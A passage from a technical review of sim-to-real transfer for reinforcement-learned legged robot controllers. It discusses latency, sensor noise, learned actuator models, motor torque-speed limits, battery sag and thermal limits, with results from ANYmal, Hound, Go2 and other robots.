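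Tan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a policy with more inputs is more likely to meet combinations on the robot that it never saw in training. Delay could also explain it, though they did not test this. A policy that reads motor angles can try to control the joints itself through a loop of 15 to 19 milliseconds. Without those angles, it has to leave joint control to the PD controller, which reacts in 3 milliseconds. Joint angles can still be usable inputs, because the gallop policy used all 12 numbers and transferred to the robot.

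### Noise, filters and irregular timing

The damping term in a PD controller needs the joint's speed, but many robots measure only its angle. Software then estimates speed by dividing the change in angle by the time between readings, which magnifies any error. Weddington and colleagues measured angle noise with a standard deviation of 0.101 radians on the Mini Pupper 2. At 25 readings per second, independent errors of that size would produce a speed error of √2 × 0.101/0.04, or about 3.6 radians per second, and the team measured 3.17. If a PD controller used that estimate with the damping gain of 1.2 from the team's simulator, noise alone would typically add almost 4 newton-meters of torque, compared with the simulated motor's limit of 5.

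Filtering reduces noise but adds delay. A simple low-pass filter with a 20 Hz cutoff delays slow movements by about 8 milliseconds, more than half the margin in the example above. If the robot has a filter and the simulator doesn't, the policy trains with less delay than it will have on the robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* therefore advises engineers to copy the hardware's filter into the simulator, with the same cutoff, order and sampling rate, and at the same place in the signal path.

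Sensor bias makes a fall more likely without causing any vibration. If a tilt sensor is off by 0.05 radians, a policy that uses it to level the body will hold the body almost 3 degrees off level and start every step closer to falling. Filters can't remove a constant error.

Irregular timing adds to both delay and noise. The Minitaur's policy ran at 150 to 200 Hz because its computer had no real-time operating system. If the software calculates speed using 5 milliseconds between two angle readings when 7 have passed, the result is 40% too high, even if both angles are perfect. Randomization often leaves this out because it draws one latency per episode, as Tan and colleagues did. That teaches a policy to cope with different constant delays, but not with a delay that changes from step to step.

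Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, describe how these errors combine on two-legged robots. The software that merges sensor readings adds drift, rounding, timing jitter and occasional missing values, which disrupt the rhythm of the gait and the strength of the feedback. They recommend training the policy on simulated estimates with the same faults, including the filters' start-up behavior.

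Sometimes a sensor reading is so noisy that the policy does better without it. Weddington and colleagues added increasing noise to their policies' joint inputs and compared the resulting gait with the gait when those inputs were set to zero. Noise with a standard deviation above about 0.2 distorted the gait more than zeroing the inputs did. On the robot, the noise in the angle readings was below that threshold, while the noise in the speed estimates was far above it. The comparison is rough for speed because the team applied the same noise level to angles, speeds and motor efforts, which have different units.

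### Delay in recent quadruped policies

On the Minitaur, the evidence that policies broke limits comes mostly from falls. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) counted violations of joint and posture limits on another quadruped, the Unitree Go2, both in simulation and on the real robot. The policies were trained with bounds on joint torque, speed and acceleration, on body tilt, and on how fast the commands could change. The paper reports the percentage of time steps in violation for the limit and joint with the most violations. For one policy, trained without an energy penalty, this was 0.86% in simulation and 0.7% on real flat ground. It rose to 14% and 15.7% on two real obstacle courses, and the robot completed none of five runs on the first course and three of five on the second.

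A policy trained with an energy penalty stayed at or below 1.2% on the same courses and completed nine of ten runs. Kordos and colleagues think timing is a likely reason for the difference. The first policy bounded, with all four feet off the ground 22 to 26% of the time, and a robot in the air can't correct its motion until it lands. The second kept at least one foot on the ground. When the team added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the bounding policy's velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 meters per second, and the second policy's rose from 0.19 to 0.26.

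This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The delay test measured velocity error rather than limit violations, and the obstacles may have exposed other errors, such as a poor map of the terrain. Noisy torque and speed estimates on the robot could also have inflated the count, although they would have affected both policies. The result shows that a policy's sensitivity to delay depends on the gait it learned, even with the same robot, limits and simulator.

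When latency is much longer than a control step, a policy also needs to account for commands it has already sent. At 25 commands per second and a delay of 76 milliseconds, about two commands are always in transit to the Mini Pupper's motors. Sensor readings don't yet reflect them, so a policy that reacts only to current readings may correct the same error twice. The usual remedy is to give the policy its recent commands as inputs or to use a network with memory. Weddington and colleagues trained four kinds of network with delays of 66 to 86 milliseconds. Only the LSTM, a type with memory, learned a stable gait without staged training.

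That network had learned to generate a walking rhythm internally. In a test on simulator data, its commands kept their shape even when the team delayed its joint inputs by a further 320 milliseconds. On the robot, only 6 of its 60 inputs came from real sensors, which measured the body's tilt and rotation. A separate model predicted the joint angles from the commands. The robot walked in every commanded direction, though it drifted clockwise. The safety drawback is that this policy gets no signal from a joint when a leg jams or hits something.

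Roboticists disagree about how much memory a policy needs. In a webinar for the company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin argued that most walking tasks require only the current state, the operator's command and the policy's last action, and that longer histories often compensate for poor system identification. He makes an exception for very poor sensors. The two positions are compatible if the disagreement comes from differences in latency. As Weddington and colleagues point out, the delay on expensive quadrupeds fits within one control step, so the last action is the only command that has yet to take effect.

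### Menlo's account of oscillation on its own robot

A simulator can have the right average latency but deliver data in the wrong order. The robotics company Menlo describes such a case on Asimov, its open-source humanoid, whose legs oscillated severely at startup. The ANYmal quadruped's limbs shook similarly, but Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* attributes Asimov's oscillation to two other faults that reinforced each other.

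One fault was in communication. The robot's computer requested each motor's state in sequence over a shared data line called a CAN bus, but the replies could arrive in a different order. The policy treated old and misordered readings as real movements and corrected them too forcefully, which made the legs vibrate. Menlo fixed this on the robot by reading the motors at the intended rate and waiting for the replies in the expected order. The other fault was in training. According to Menlo's *Deep Dive*, the PD gains in the simulator made the joints underdamped, meaning that they overshot and swung back before settling. The policy learned to control joints like these and kept overshooting on hardware, where the motors' own gains were fine. Menlo reports that neither fix was enough alone.

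This account comes from Menlo itself and includes no trial counts or torque measurements. Menlo says the policy's output matched the response of an underdamped system, but a well-damped loop oscillates in much the same way when its delay is just below the level that would make it unstable, so the match can't distinguish low damping from delay. Menlo also reports that fixing either fault alone failed, which is better evidence that both mattered.

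Menlo's training simulator reproduces the order in which the robot reads its joints. Menlo's *Understanding Your Simulation Environment* notes that a simulator delivers all joint readings at the same instant by default. Menlo's training simulator instead divides the joints into three groups by when the robot reads them, according to *Reinforcement Learning Simulation Training Environment*. Readings are up to two steps old in the first group, up to one step old in the second, and current in the third. A single random latency for the whole robot would not make one joint's reading older than its neighbor's.

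The company also runs the robot's actual firmware against the simulator before hardware tests. Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026) reports that the motor's datasheet gives a response time of 0.4 milliseconds, but the real response time fluctuates. A program between the simulator and the firmware therefore delays each reply by a random 0.4 to 2 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the margins calculated above, so they are unlikely to destabilize a joint directly. They can, however, expose software faults, such as a control loop that finishes before the motor's reply arrives and then acts on the previous one.

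## Elastic actuators on the ANYmal quadruped

Tan and colleagues could correct the Minitaur's motor model by hand because its motors drive the legs without gears. The ANYmal quadruped has a gearbox and a spring in each of its 12 actuators, and a hand-built model of them failed. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced that model with a small neural network trained on measurements from the robot. Policies trained with this network walked, ran and got up after falls on the real robot. Several later quadruped projects adopted the method.

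### A motor behind a spring

An electric motor usually needs a high gear ratio to produce enough torque for a large leg. Ha and colleagues explain that the static friction in such a gearbox prevents engineers from controlling the joint's torque through the motor current alone. One solution is to place a spring between the gearbox and the joint, which makes a series-elastic actuator. Two angle sensors measure how far the spring has twisted, and the twist gives the torque:

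τ = kₛ(φ − θ)

Here φ is the gearbox output angle, θ is the joint angle and kₛ is the spring stiffness. The spring also helps the actuator survive impacts.

The spring's disadvantage is a slower response, because the motor can change the torque only by winding or unwinding the spring. For example, a hypothetical actuator might have a spring stiffness of 250 newton-meters per radian and a gearbox output that turns at no more than 10 radians per second. If the joint is still, raising the torque by 5 newton-meters requires twisting the spring by 0.02 radians, which takes at least 2 milliseconds. Raising it by 40 newton-meters requires a twist of 0.16 radians, which takes at least 16 milliseconds. The delay depends on the size of the torque change, so a simulator with one fixed latency can't model both changes correctly.

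The spring also limits the actuator's bandwidth, the range of frequencies at which it can follow a command. If a policy commands the invented actuator to alternate between +20 and −20 newton-meters, each reversal takes at least 16 milliseconds, so the torque can't reach its targets above about 31 full cycles per second.

ANYmal's actuators also have internal states that the policy cannot observe. A PD controller turns the position command into a desired torque, a second controller turns the torque into a current, and a third turns the current into motor voltages. The next torque depends on the motor's speed and on values stored inside these controllers, none of which the robot's sensors report. The same joint angle, joint speed and command can therefore produce different torques, depending on whether the motor is winding or unwinding the spring. An earlier hand-built model of this kind of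 actuator had nearly 100 parameters, which engineers had to estimate from experiments or accept from data sheets without verification.

### Two policies that could not take a step

Hwangbo and colleagues trained walking policies with three different actuator models, keeping the rest of the procedure the same, to find out how much the model mattered. The ideal model delivered any commanded torque instantly. The analytical model ran the actuator's real control code with parameters from experiments and design files, and the team spent more than a week tuning values such as its latency, damping and friction by hand. The third model was the neural network.

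With the policies trained on the ideal or analytical actuator model, the robot's limbs shook violently and it could not take a single step without falling. The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without a failure. All three policies were trained with the same domain randomization, which varied link masses by up to 15% and added noise to the joint speeds, but this didn't make up for a wrong actuator model.

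Hwangbo and colleagues think the two models probably failed because they did not account properly for delays. This fits what happened on the Minitaur, where policies that reacted too strongly for the real delay began to oscillate. The analytical model included several delays tuned to real data, but a response time that changes with the size of the command is hard to tune by hand. The experiment doesn't isolate delay, because the ideal model also left out friction and limited bandwidth, and the team reports no test in which only the delay changed.

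The only evidence from these runs is video, without logs of torque, current or joint speed, so any violation other than the falls is inferred from the shaking. When the limbs shake violently, the motors may well be swinging from one torque limit to the other, but the same shaking could also occur at torques within the actuators' rating.

### How the actuator network works

The network replaces everything between the position command and the torque at the joint, including the controllers, the communication delays and the spring. For each joint, it takes the current position error and speed, along with their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, and uses three layers of 32 units to compute a torque. The simulator still uses ordinary equations of motion for the robot's rigid links, since these are accurate enough.

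The earlier readings help the network estimate the hidden states. If the position error has been large for 0.02 seconds, the motor has had time to wind the spring, whereas a new error has not yet produced much torque. The history therefore has to be longer than the communication delays and the mechanical response time combined. However, adding more readings makes the network overfit more easily.

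The team collected training data while a simple hand-written controller moved ANYmal's feet along sine waves with amplitudes of 5 to 10 centimeters. The feet repeatedly touched and left the ground, and the team also disturbed the robot by hand. The 12 actuators are identical, so they all supplied examples for the same network. Less than four minutes of recording at 400 Hz gave more than a million samples.

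The sine waves ranged from 1 to 25 cycles per second. A network trained on a narrower range made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally during policy training. Errors in a learned actuator model can therefore cause vibration in simulation that the real actuator would not produce.

On data held back from training, the network's average torque error was 0.740 newton-meters, against 3.55 for the ideal model. On data recorded while the trained policies ran on the robot, the errors rose to 0.966 and 5.74.

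The network's error was larger partly because the policies moved the joints differently from the sine-wave controller, through combinations of position error and speed that may be rare in the recordings. But the ideal model's error rose by 62%, twice the network's 31%, and unfamiliar data can't explain that because the ideal model wasn't fitted to data. The policies' motions must also have been harder to predict, perhaps because the torque changed faster.

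An average error of 0.966 newton-meters is about 2% of the actuator's maximum torque of 40 newton-meters. But a joint exceeds its limit at peaks in torque, where the error can be much larger than the average.

### Running at the limit and getting up again

Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate policy to run as fast as possible. At a commanded speed of 1.6 meters per second, it reached 1.58 in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, 25% above ANYmal's previous record. In the real run, it used the full 40 newton-meters of torque and the maximum joint speed of 12 radians per second. The team considers this a success because earlier controllers could not account for such limits when planning a motion.

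Reaching maximum torque is not a constraint violation, but if the robot stumbles while a knee is already at 40 newton-meters, the actuator has no more torque to catch it. The torque log also doesn't record how far the policy's commands exceeded the maximum. The PD gain was 50 newton-meters per radian, so, ignoring damping, a target 0.8 radians ahead of the joint requires 40 newton-meters and a target 1.2 radians ahead requires 60, but the log records both as 40.

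The reward's penalties on torque and joint speed did not keep the policy away from the 40 newton-meter torque maximum. An engineer who wants a reserve has to build it into training, for example by capping the simulated torque at 35 newton-meters so that the policy learns to run with less.

The recovery policy rolls ANYmal onto its feet after a fall, and the team tested it from nine poses, one almost upside down. It worked on the first attempt on hardware, but its success rate reached 100% only after the team gave up some margin by relaxing the constraint on joint velocity. In training, the constraint was a penalty, which the published version applies to any joint turning faster than 8 radians per second. Hwangbo and colleagues give neither the earlier success rate nor the size of the change, so it isn't clear how much margin the team gave up.

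Rolling over takes momentum, which is probably why the stricter setting caused failures. A speed limit well below the hardware's maximum leaves a margin for simulator errors, but if the limit is too low, the robot can't get up. Some margin probably remained here, because the joints mostly turned at less than 6 radians per second during recovery, though brief peaks may have been higher.

The 100% also measures only whether the robot stood up. The team had difficulty expressing hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts as costs, and revised the cost function several times before the motion looked safe. The paper reports no contact forces from the hardware tests.

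The policies kept working for more than three months, through wear, about 2 kilograms of changes to the robot's equipment and a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff. A stiffer spring needs less winding, so the replacement shortened the delay. In the invented example above, it would cut the 16 milliseconds to about 5. The replacement therefore doesn't show that the policies would have tolerated a softer spring or a slower motor.

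### Motions missing from the data

Ha and colleagues report that most new legged robots use motors with low gear ratios, which need no spring. Learned actuator models remain in use for ANYmal and for machines with more complicated drives. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) report in *Towards bridging the gap* that ANYmal's current network adds an LSTM and uses more training data than the 2019 version. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) criticizes learned actuator models for requiring torque sensors, which are often too expensive, and data that cover everything the robot may encounter. Some newer methods avoid the sensors by fitting the model to joint angles alone, but they still need data that cover the same range.

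It is hard to collect data with that coverage on a robot that can't yet walk properly. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked with Lenovo's six-legged robot, the Saturn Lite. With their first policy, trained using ordinary domain randomization, the real robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward. They trained an actuator network on data from the backward walking, then used that network to train a new policy. With the new policy, the robot walked forward somewhat unsteadily on flat ground but failed on stairs. Hu and colleagues suspect that the cause was the data, which contained only backward walking on a flat floor.

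They eventually solved the problem without the network. They measured a lower-leg motor and found about nine times as much static friction as in the Unitree Go1's, much of it from waterproof seals. A policy trained with randomized static friction climbed the stairs. For this robot, adding static friction to the simulator's equations worked better than learning a model of the whole actuator from a narrow recording.

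*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a similar problem on the humanoid Digit. Its method adjusts the simulator until the simulated motion data resemble the robot's. Digit fell when it tried to walk backward, so the recordings contained no valid examples of the motion that needed correcting, and the method could not find simulator settings that reproduced the fall.

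Large machines add a further difficulty, because collecting data without a reliable controller can damage them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, had 20 seconds of walking from a quadruped that weighs more than 300 kilograms. The group, which again included Hwangbo, went back to a hand-built model, this time with only four coefficients:

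τ′ = c₁(a − θ) + (1 − c₂)τ − c₃ω + c₄(a − θ)·max(−τ·sgn(a − θ), 0)

Here τ is the present torque, τ′ is the torque one step later, a is the target angle, θ is the joint angle and ω is the joint speed. The c₁ term builds torque toward the target, the c₂ term accounts for lost pressure and the c₃ term accounts for fluid resistance. The c₄ term acts only when the torque and the position error have opposite signs, which the team associates with sudden impacts.

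In five walking tests, three kinds of neural network fitted to the same 20 seconds of data had torque errors 3.7 to 5.6 times as large as the formula's. They did even worse during policy training. A simulated robot learning to walk falls constantly, and the recording of ordinary walking contained few such impacts. The networks often produced unreasonable torques in these situations, and training failed. The formula still produced usable values because its few terms restrict what it can predict.

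This result doesn't contradict the one on ANYmal. The ANYmal network was trained on more than a million samples from identical actuators, and the hand-built alternative was complicated and partly tuned by hand. Lee and colleagues trained their networks on very little data, so their comparison is evidence against using small datasets more than against networks in general.

Their hardware tests also compared the real torque with its target, a measurement the ANYmal ablation lacked. One policy, trained without an actuator model, commanded torques directly. At higher speeds the real torque lagged behind its target, and the robot lost its balance and tipped forward. The policy trained with the formula walked steadily at 1 meter per second on a flat indoor floor, with a crane to keep the robot from tipping over. The team did not test the model under abrupt changes of direction or extreme outside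 forces.

More data helps, but a policy can still move in ways the recordings don't contain. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 1.4 hours of motion on PAMY2, a four-jointed arm whose tendons are pulled by air-driven artificial muscles. For a reaching task, 33 minutes of data were enough. The recorded motions were fairly smooth. When they cut the penalty on abrupt changes in command to a fifth of its original value, the policies became jittery, the actuator model had to predict motions unlike any in its data, and success on the real arm fell in all three tasks. Besides reducing wear, a smoothness penalty can thus improve safety by keeping the policy to motions that its actuator model predicts accurately.

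Schneider and colleagues also trained five networks and penalized the policy wherever the networks' predictions disagreed, since disagreement suggests a lack of data. Using several networks helped most when the dataset was small. With the full dataset, removing the disagreement penalty hurt table tennis but had mixed effects on the other two tasks. The team expects the model to be less accurate under much heavier loads or when the robot touches its surroundings. PAMY2's tendons stretch and its printed parts deform, so the team has to collect new data and retrain regularly.

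Collecting data safely also leaves gaps in the model's training data. To protect the arm, Schneider and colleagues limited the muscle pressures so that no joint could reach its end stop, and they slowed any joint that went above a set speed. The model therefore has no examples at the end stops and few at high speed, so a simulated check that a policy respects the position and speed limits is least reliable close to them.

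Even a perfect actuator model leaves out the rest of the robot's hardware. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) trained a quadruped with an arm on its back to throw, lift and pull. They learned corrections to the arm's simulated torques from about 50 seconds of wave-shaped commands per actuator and five minutes of random ones, and avoided data from policies in order to cover more kinds of motion. During development, two of the arm's links failed and a third deformed slightly because the fast motions stressed the material beyond its yield strength. The team had to reinforce the links with extra supports and an aluminum tube. A standard rigid-body simulator does not show such failures, because its links cannot bend or break.

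## Torque, speed and battery limits in fast running and jumping

ANYmal's actuator network learned the limits of the robot's motors from recordings. On robots with simpler drives, engineers can calculate most of those limits from the motor's electrical properties, but many simulators instead read one maximum torque and one maximum speed per joint from the robot's description file. A simulated joint can then produce full torque at full speed, which no electric motor can do.

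### The torque-speed envelope

A motor's torque comes from the current in its windings, and it takes voltage to drive that current through the winding resistance. A turning motor also generates a back voltage, which opposes the supply and grows with speed. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, write the voltage a motor needs as

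V = (R/Kₜ)τ + ω/Kᵥ

Here R is the winding resistance, τ the torque, ω the speed, and Kₜ and Kᵥ are constants of the motor. V cannot exceed the supply voltage V₀, so the torque available at a given speed is

τ ≤ (Kₜ/R)(V₀ − ω/Kᵥ)

When a motor is at rest, the whole supply voltage can drive current. As speed rises, the available torque falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the motor's back voltage equals the supply voltage. A current cap, which keeps the windings from burning out, limits torque at low speeds.

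Suppose a simulator allows 40 newton-meters of torque at any speed, while the real motor's maximum torque falls linearly from 40 newton-meters at rest to zero at 30 radians per second. At 20 radians per second, the policy can use 40 newton-meters in simulation, but the real motor can supply only 40 × (1 − 20/30), or 13.3.

The torque-speed envelope is wider when the motor brakes, because the back voltage then helps drive the current. Braking also sends current back to the battery, so Shin and colleagues charged their robot's 84-volt battery to only 81 volts to leave room for it.

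### Effects that shrink the envelope

The equation assumes that torque is proportional to current. But at high current the motor's iron core saturates, and each additional ampere adds less torque. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion* that winding inductance also uses some of the voltage. That share grows with both speed and torque, so a straight-line envelope overstates the available torque most when the motor is producing high torque at high speed.

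Gearing can make one joint's limit depend on another joint. In the quadruped that Shin and colleagues used, the knee motor sits behind the hip, and their gearing equations give its speed as

ω_motor = G·ω_knee + ω_hip

where G is the knee's gear ratio. A swinging hip can therefore use up part of the knee motor's speed range. A separate limit for each joint cannot express this, although the effect is small when G is large.

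Heat also reduces the available torque, because the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius. A winding that is 60 degrees hotter has 24% more resistance, which would lower the 13.3 newton-meters in the example to about 10.8.

The battery often has the largest effect, because all the joints share it and its voltage drops under load. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a PM-01 humanoid to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. Their simulated battery starts at 51 volts and loses 0.0375 volts per newton-meter of torque, summed over all joints, with a lag of about 0.1 seconds. The simulator scales each motor's maximum torque and speed by the remaining fraction of the voltage.

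On the real robot, the voltage fell as low as 34.7 volts, or 68% of nominal. With the same sag, the motor in the example could produce at most 27.2 newton-meters at rest and would have a top speed of 20.4 radians per second. At 20 radians per second, it could produce only about half a newton-meter.

### How missing torque becomes a fall

Suppose the same motor, with a full battery, swings a leg forward from the hip, and the policy commands full torque throughout. The leg is 0.5 meters long and has an inertia of 0.2 kg·m². In the simulator, it reaches 20 radians per second after 0.1 seconds and has swung 1 radian. The real motor loses torque as the leg speeds up, so after 0.1 seconds the leg is turning at 14.6 radians per second and has swung only 0.81 radians, which puts the foot about 9.5 centimeters behind its simulated position. The leg needs about 12 more milliseconds to reach 1 radian,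 and a robot running at 5 meters per second travels 6 centimeters in that time.

The foot therefore lands late and too far back, so the ground pushes on the body from behind the intended point and tips it forward. To catch the body, the next leg has to swing farther and faster, at speeds where its motor can produce even less torque. The PD controller responds to the growing error with a larger command, but the motor is already delivering all it can. Torque also drops during push-off, because the knee turns fastest just before the foot leaves the ground. A weaker push shortens the flight and leaves the other legs less time to swing.

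None of this needs to damage a motor. The limit that the robot eventually breaks is usually the one on balance or clearance.

### Sprinting with and without the envelope

Shin and colleagues tested this on the KAIST Hound, a 45-kilogram quadruped. They trained one policy in a simulator that limited each motor's torque to its envelope and another without that limit. Both ran at 6.5 meters per second in simulation. The team then tested both on a treadmill, raising the speed in steps of 0.5 meters per second, and counted a speed as reached if the robot held it for 10 seconds. The policy trained with the limit reached 6.5 meters per second, at the time a record for a legged robot with electric motors. The policy trained without it reached 4.5 meters per second and fell at 5.

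Other changes mattered less. Hound reached 5.5 meters per second with its original, heavier feet and 6.0 without a reward for a symmetrical gait.

The speed at which the trouble began also suggests that leaving out the envelope caused it. Below 3 meters per second, the policy trained without the envelope demanded only torques that the motors could deliver. Above 3.5 meters per second, the gap between its simulated and real rewards kept widening until the robot fell, while the gap for the policy trained with the envelope stopped growing. The paper gives only the best speed for each type of controller, so it is unclear how much that speed would vary across training runs.

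Tao and colleagues added inductance and core saturation to the envelope for BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram quadruped. They compared policies in MuJoCo with realistic motor limits:

| Motor model in training | Top speed in MuJoCo (m/s) | Body rocking, relative to full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 12.4 | 1.00 |
| Straight-line envelope, no inductance effect | 11.7 | 1.07 |
| Constant torque and speed limits | 11.0 | 1.21 |

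The policy trained with constant limits had learned to rely on hip power that the motors could not supply. When the realistic limits cut that power, the body pitched back and forth near top speed. Tao and colleagues also kept each new speed command close to the robot's current speed during training. Dropping this method lowered the top speed to 11.0 as well, even with the full motor model.

The real robot reached 13.2 meters per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors, where it ran 100 meters in 11.67 seconds. Tao and colleagues report hardware runs only for the full method, not for a policy trained without the envelope. They say BlackPanther2 lost less speed between simulation and outdoor running than earlier robots did. Compared with Hound, the loss was smaller only as a percentage. BlackPanther2 lost 0.75 meters per second, or 6%, and Hound lost 0.6, or 9%.

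### Jumping up stairs

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Agile Continuous Jumping in Discontinuous Terrains*, trained a Unitree Go1 to jump up stairs, usually two steps at a time. They used a dynamometer to measure a motor's output torque at different commanded torques and found that the output leveled off at high commands. They added the measured curve and a 50-millisecond camera delay to the simulator. The real robot climbed a 14-step staircase in 4.5 seconds.

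The team also trained a version without these measurements. It climbed all 14 steps in simulation, but on the real staircase it jumped very fast and crashed into the stair edges. Yang and colleagues say the likely cause is that this version was trained without motor saturation, but it also seems to have been trained without the camera delay, which may have contributed. At the robot's average forward speed of 0.8 meters per second, a 50-millisecond delay misplaces a stair by 4 centimeters. Training randomly shifted the stair positions by up to 8 centimeters, which should cover that error, but perhaps not the larger error of a policy that jumps much faster.

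A simulator can also have the wrong maximum torque. *SONIC-K1* (2026) describes a motion-tracking policy for the K1, a small humanoid from Booster. Training allowed 112 newton-meters at the knee, while Booster's limit for the real robot is 40. The other leg limits were about twice Booster's values. On hardware, the legs shook during steps and turns. Training also left out actuation delay, and in simulation the policy's success rate fell from 98.5% to 56% when the delay rose from 20 to 40 milliseconds. Either the wrong torque limits or the missing delay could have caused the shaking.

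### Clipping, penalties and constraints

Hound's simulator clipped torque, replacing any impossible value with the nearest one the motor could deliver. Clipping corrects the physics but does not discourage excessive commands. If the motor can deliver 13.3 newton-meters, commands for 15 and 60 have the same effect, and a penalty on delivered torque is the same for both. A policy that benefits from more force can therefore learn to command far more torque than the motor can deliver and stay at the limit. As on ANYmal, that leaves no reserve for a stumble, and if a low battery or a hot winding lowers the real motor's limit, the policy immediately loses torque it relies on.

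Hound's training penalized abrupt changes in the policy's commands before they were clipped, so a sudden demand for impossible torque still lowered the reward. The policy issued commands outside the envelope less often than in training without clipping. When Shin and colleagues removed this penalty, the controller vibrated on the real robot.

Ongan and colleagues penalized the clipped amount directly, though for joint angles instead of torques. A filter on the robot keeps each target angle within a safe range, and in training the policy was penalized for every correction the filter made. Without that penalty, it could have learned to rely on the filter. The team also varied the motors' maximum torque and speed between 80% and 100% of nominal, so that the policy could not depend on one exact set of limits.

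Clipping suits physical limits because a real motor saturates in much the same way. It poorly models a fuse or an over-current trip, which cuts the power when the limit is exceeded. For these protective limits, training needs a penalty or a constraint with its own budget.

*Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025) compares the two on an ANYmal with an arm, whose current a fuse limited to 8 amperes. The team estimated the arm's current from its heat losses and mechanical power, divided by the voltage. A policy trained with soft penalties on excess current still broke the limit. A policy trained with a constraint stayed below it, and never exceeded it on hardware. (ANYmal's battery has a current ceiling of its own.)

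### Brownouts and over-current trips

Before Ongan and colleagues modeled battery sag, the jump to the monkey bars drew so much current that the robot browned out, meaning that the voltage fell too low to keep it running. After they added the battery model and a penalty on voltages below 40 volts, no hardware trial ended in a brownout, and the robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials. The voltage still fell to 34.7 volts, well below the penalty's threshold. The team describes only what happened with neither change and with both, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

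Landings can trigger a robot's protection even when each motor stays within its torque-speed envelope. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to do flips, breakdancing and acrobatics, adding their fixes one at a time. A torque-speed envelope was enough to make the flips stable. Breakdancing also needed wider domain randomization. The acrobatic motions still failed with both fixes, mainly because over-current or excessive braking triggered the robot's protection.

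During a hard landing, the knee motors absorb energy quickly as they resist the bending of the legs. The team penalized braking power above a threshold, mainly at the knees, and the acrobatic motions became stable. Randomizing friction or starting posture could not have taught the policy to avoid tripping the protection circuit, because the simulator did not model that circuit. The paper rates each combination of fixes as stable, unstable or failing, but gives no trial counts. The complete system succeeded in 91% of 157 attempts on real hardware.

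### Overheating

Most of a motor's heat comes from its winding resistance and grows with the square of the torque. A single motor warms according to

C·dT/dt = P − g(T − Tₐ)

where C is its heat capacity, P the heating power, g the rate at which it sheds heat per degree, and Tₐ the temperature of the surroundings. If the robot keeps the same gait, the motor settles at Tₐ + P/g, but this takes many minutes. On the Unitree Go2, an extra 10 watts warms a motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds and by about 20 degrees in the long run. A training episode often lasts only seconds, so a penalty on temperature barely distinguishes a gait that will overheat the motor from one that won't.

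Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* by penalizing the temperatures at which the motors would eventually settle. They fitted a model of heat flow between the 12 motors and the body, which had an average error below 1°C in tests on two robots. During training, the simulator averages each joint's squared torque and speed over about a second, solves 13 linear equations for the settling temperatures and penalizes mainly the hottest motors. The policy receives no temperature readings.

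A Go2 then walked at 1 meter per second with a 5-kilogram load. The robot shuts down when any motor reaches about 86°C. Under an ordinary learned policy, a motor reached that temperature after 19 minutes. Under the new policy, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14°C below the threshold. Each policy was run only once, but the room was cooler during the ordinary policy's run, which favored that policy.

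The heat model predicted that the ordinary policy's gait would overheat the motors even in simulation, with the hottest settling at about 131°C with the load. The simulator had never calculated a temperature, so the cause was a missing limit more than faulty physics. A heavier penalty on squared torque, which is a much simpler fix, might also have prevented the shutdown. In simulation, a policy with that penalty settled at 80°C, compared with 72°C for the new policy, but Ségas and colleagues report no endurance run of the simpler policy on the robot.

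Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, instead gave the policy its motor temperatures as input. They started training episodes with motors near a 60°C limit and penalized any motor that heated too quickly for its remaining margin. On a Unitree A1 carrying a 3-kilogram load, a policy trained without this penalty stopped after 7 minutes because a knee motor overheated. The new policy walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. However, the motors' starting temperatures differed between the outdoor runs. In both studies, the policies that kept the motors cooler also carried the body higher, which straightens the legs and reduces the knee torque needed to support the same weight.

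According to Ségas and colleagues, Qian's method can make a robot walk cautiously even when its motors are cool, which hinders it on slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a normal walking policy first, then a second policy that adjusts the first policy's commands as the motors warm.

Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, report that on level ground at 1 meter per second, the robot overheated after 34 minutes with the manufacturer's controller, while its temperature leveled off at around 60°C with a learned policy. Thermal protection still stopped the robot during a run on an outdoor course. Its wheels also became tangled with another robot's on that course, and the motors kept exerting torque until it came free,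 a load that a temperature forecast based on steady walking would not cover.

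## System identification on ANYmal and Spot

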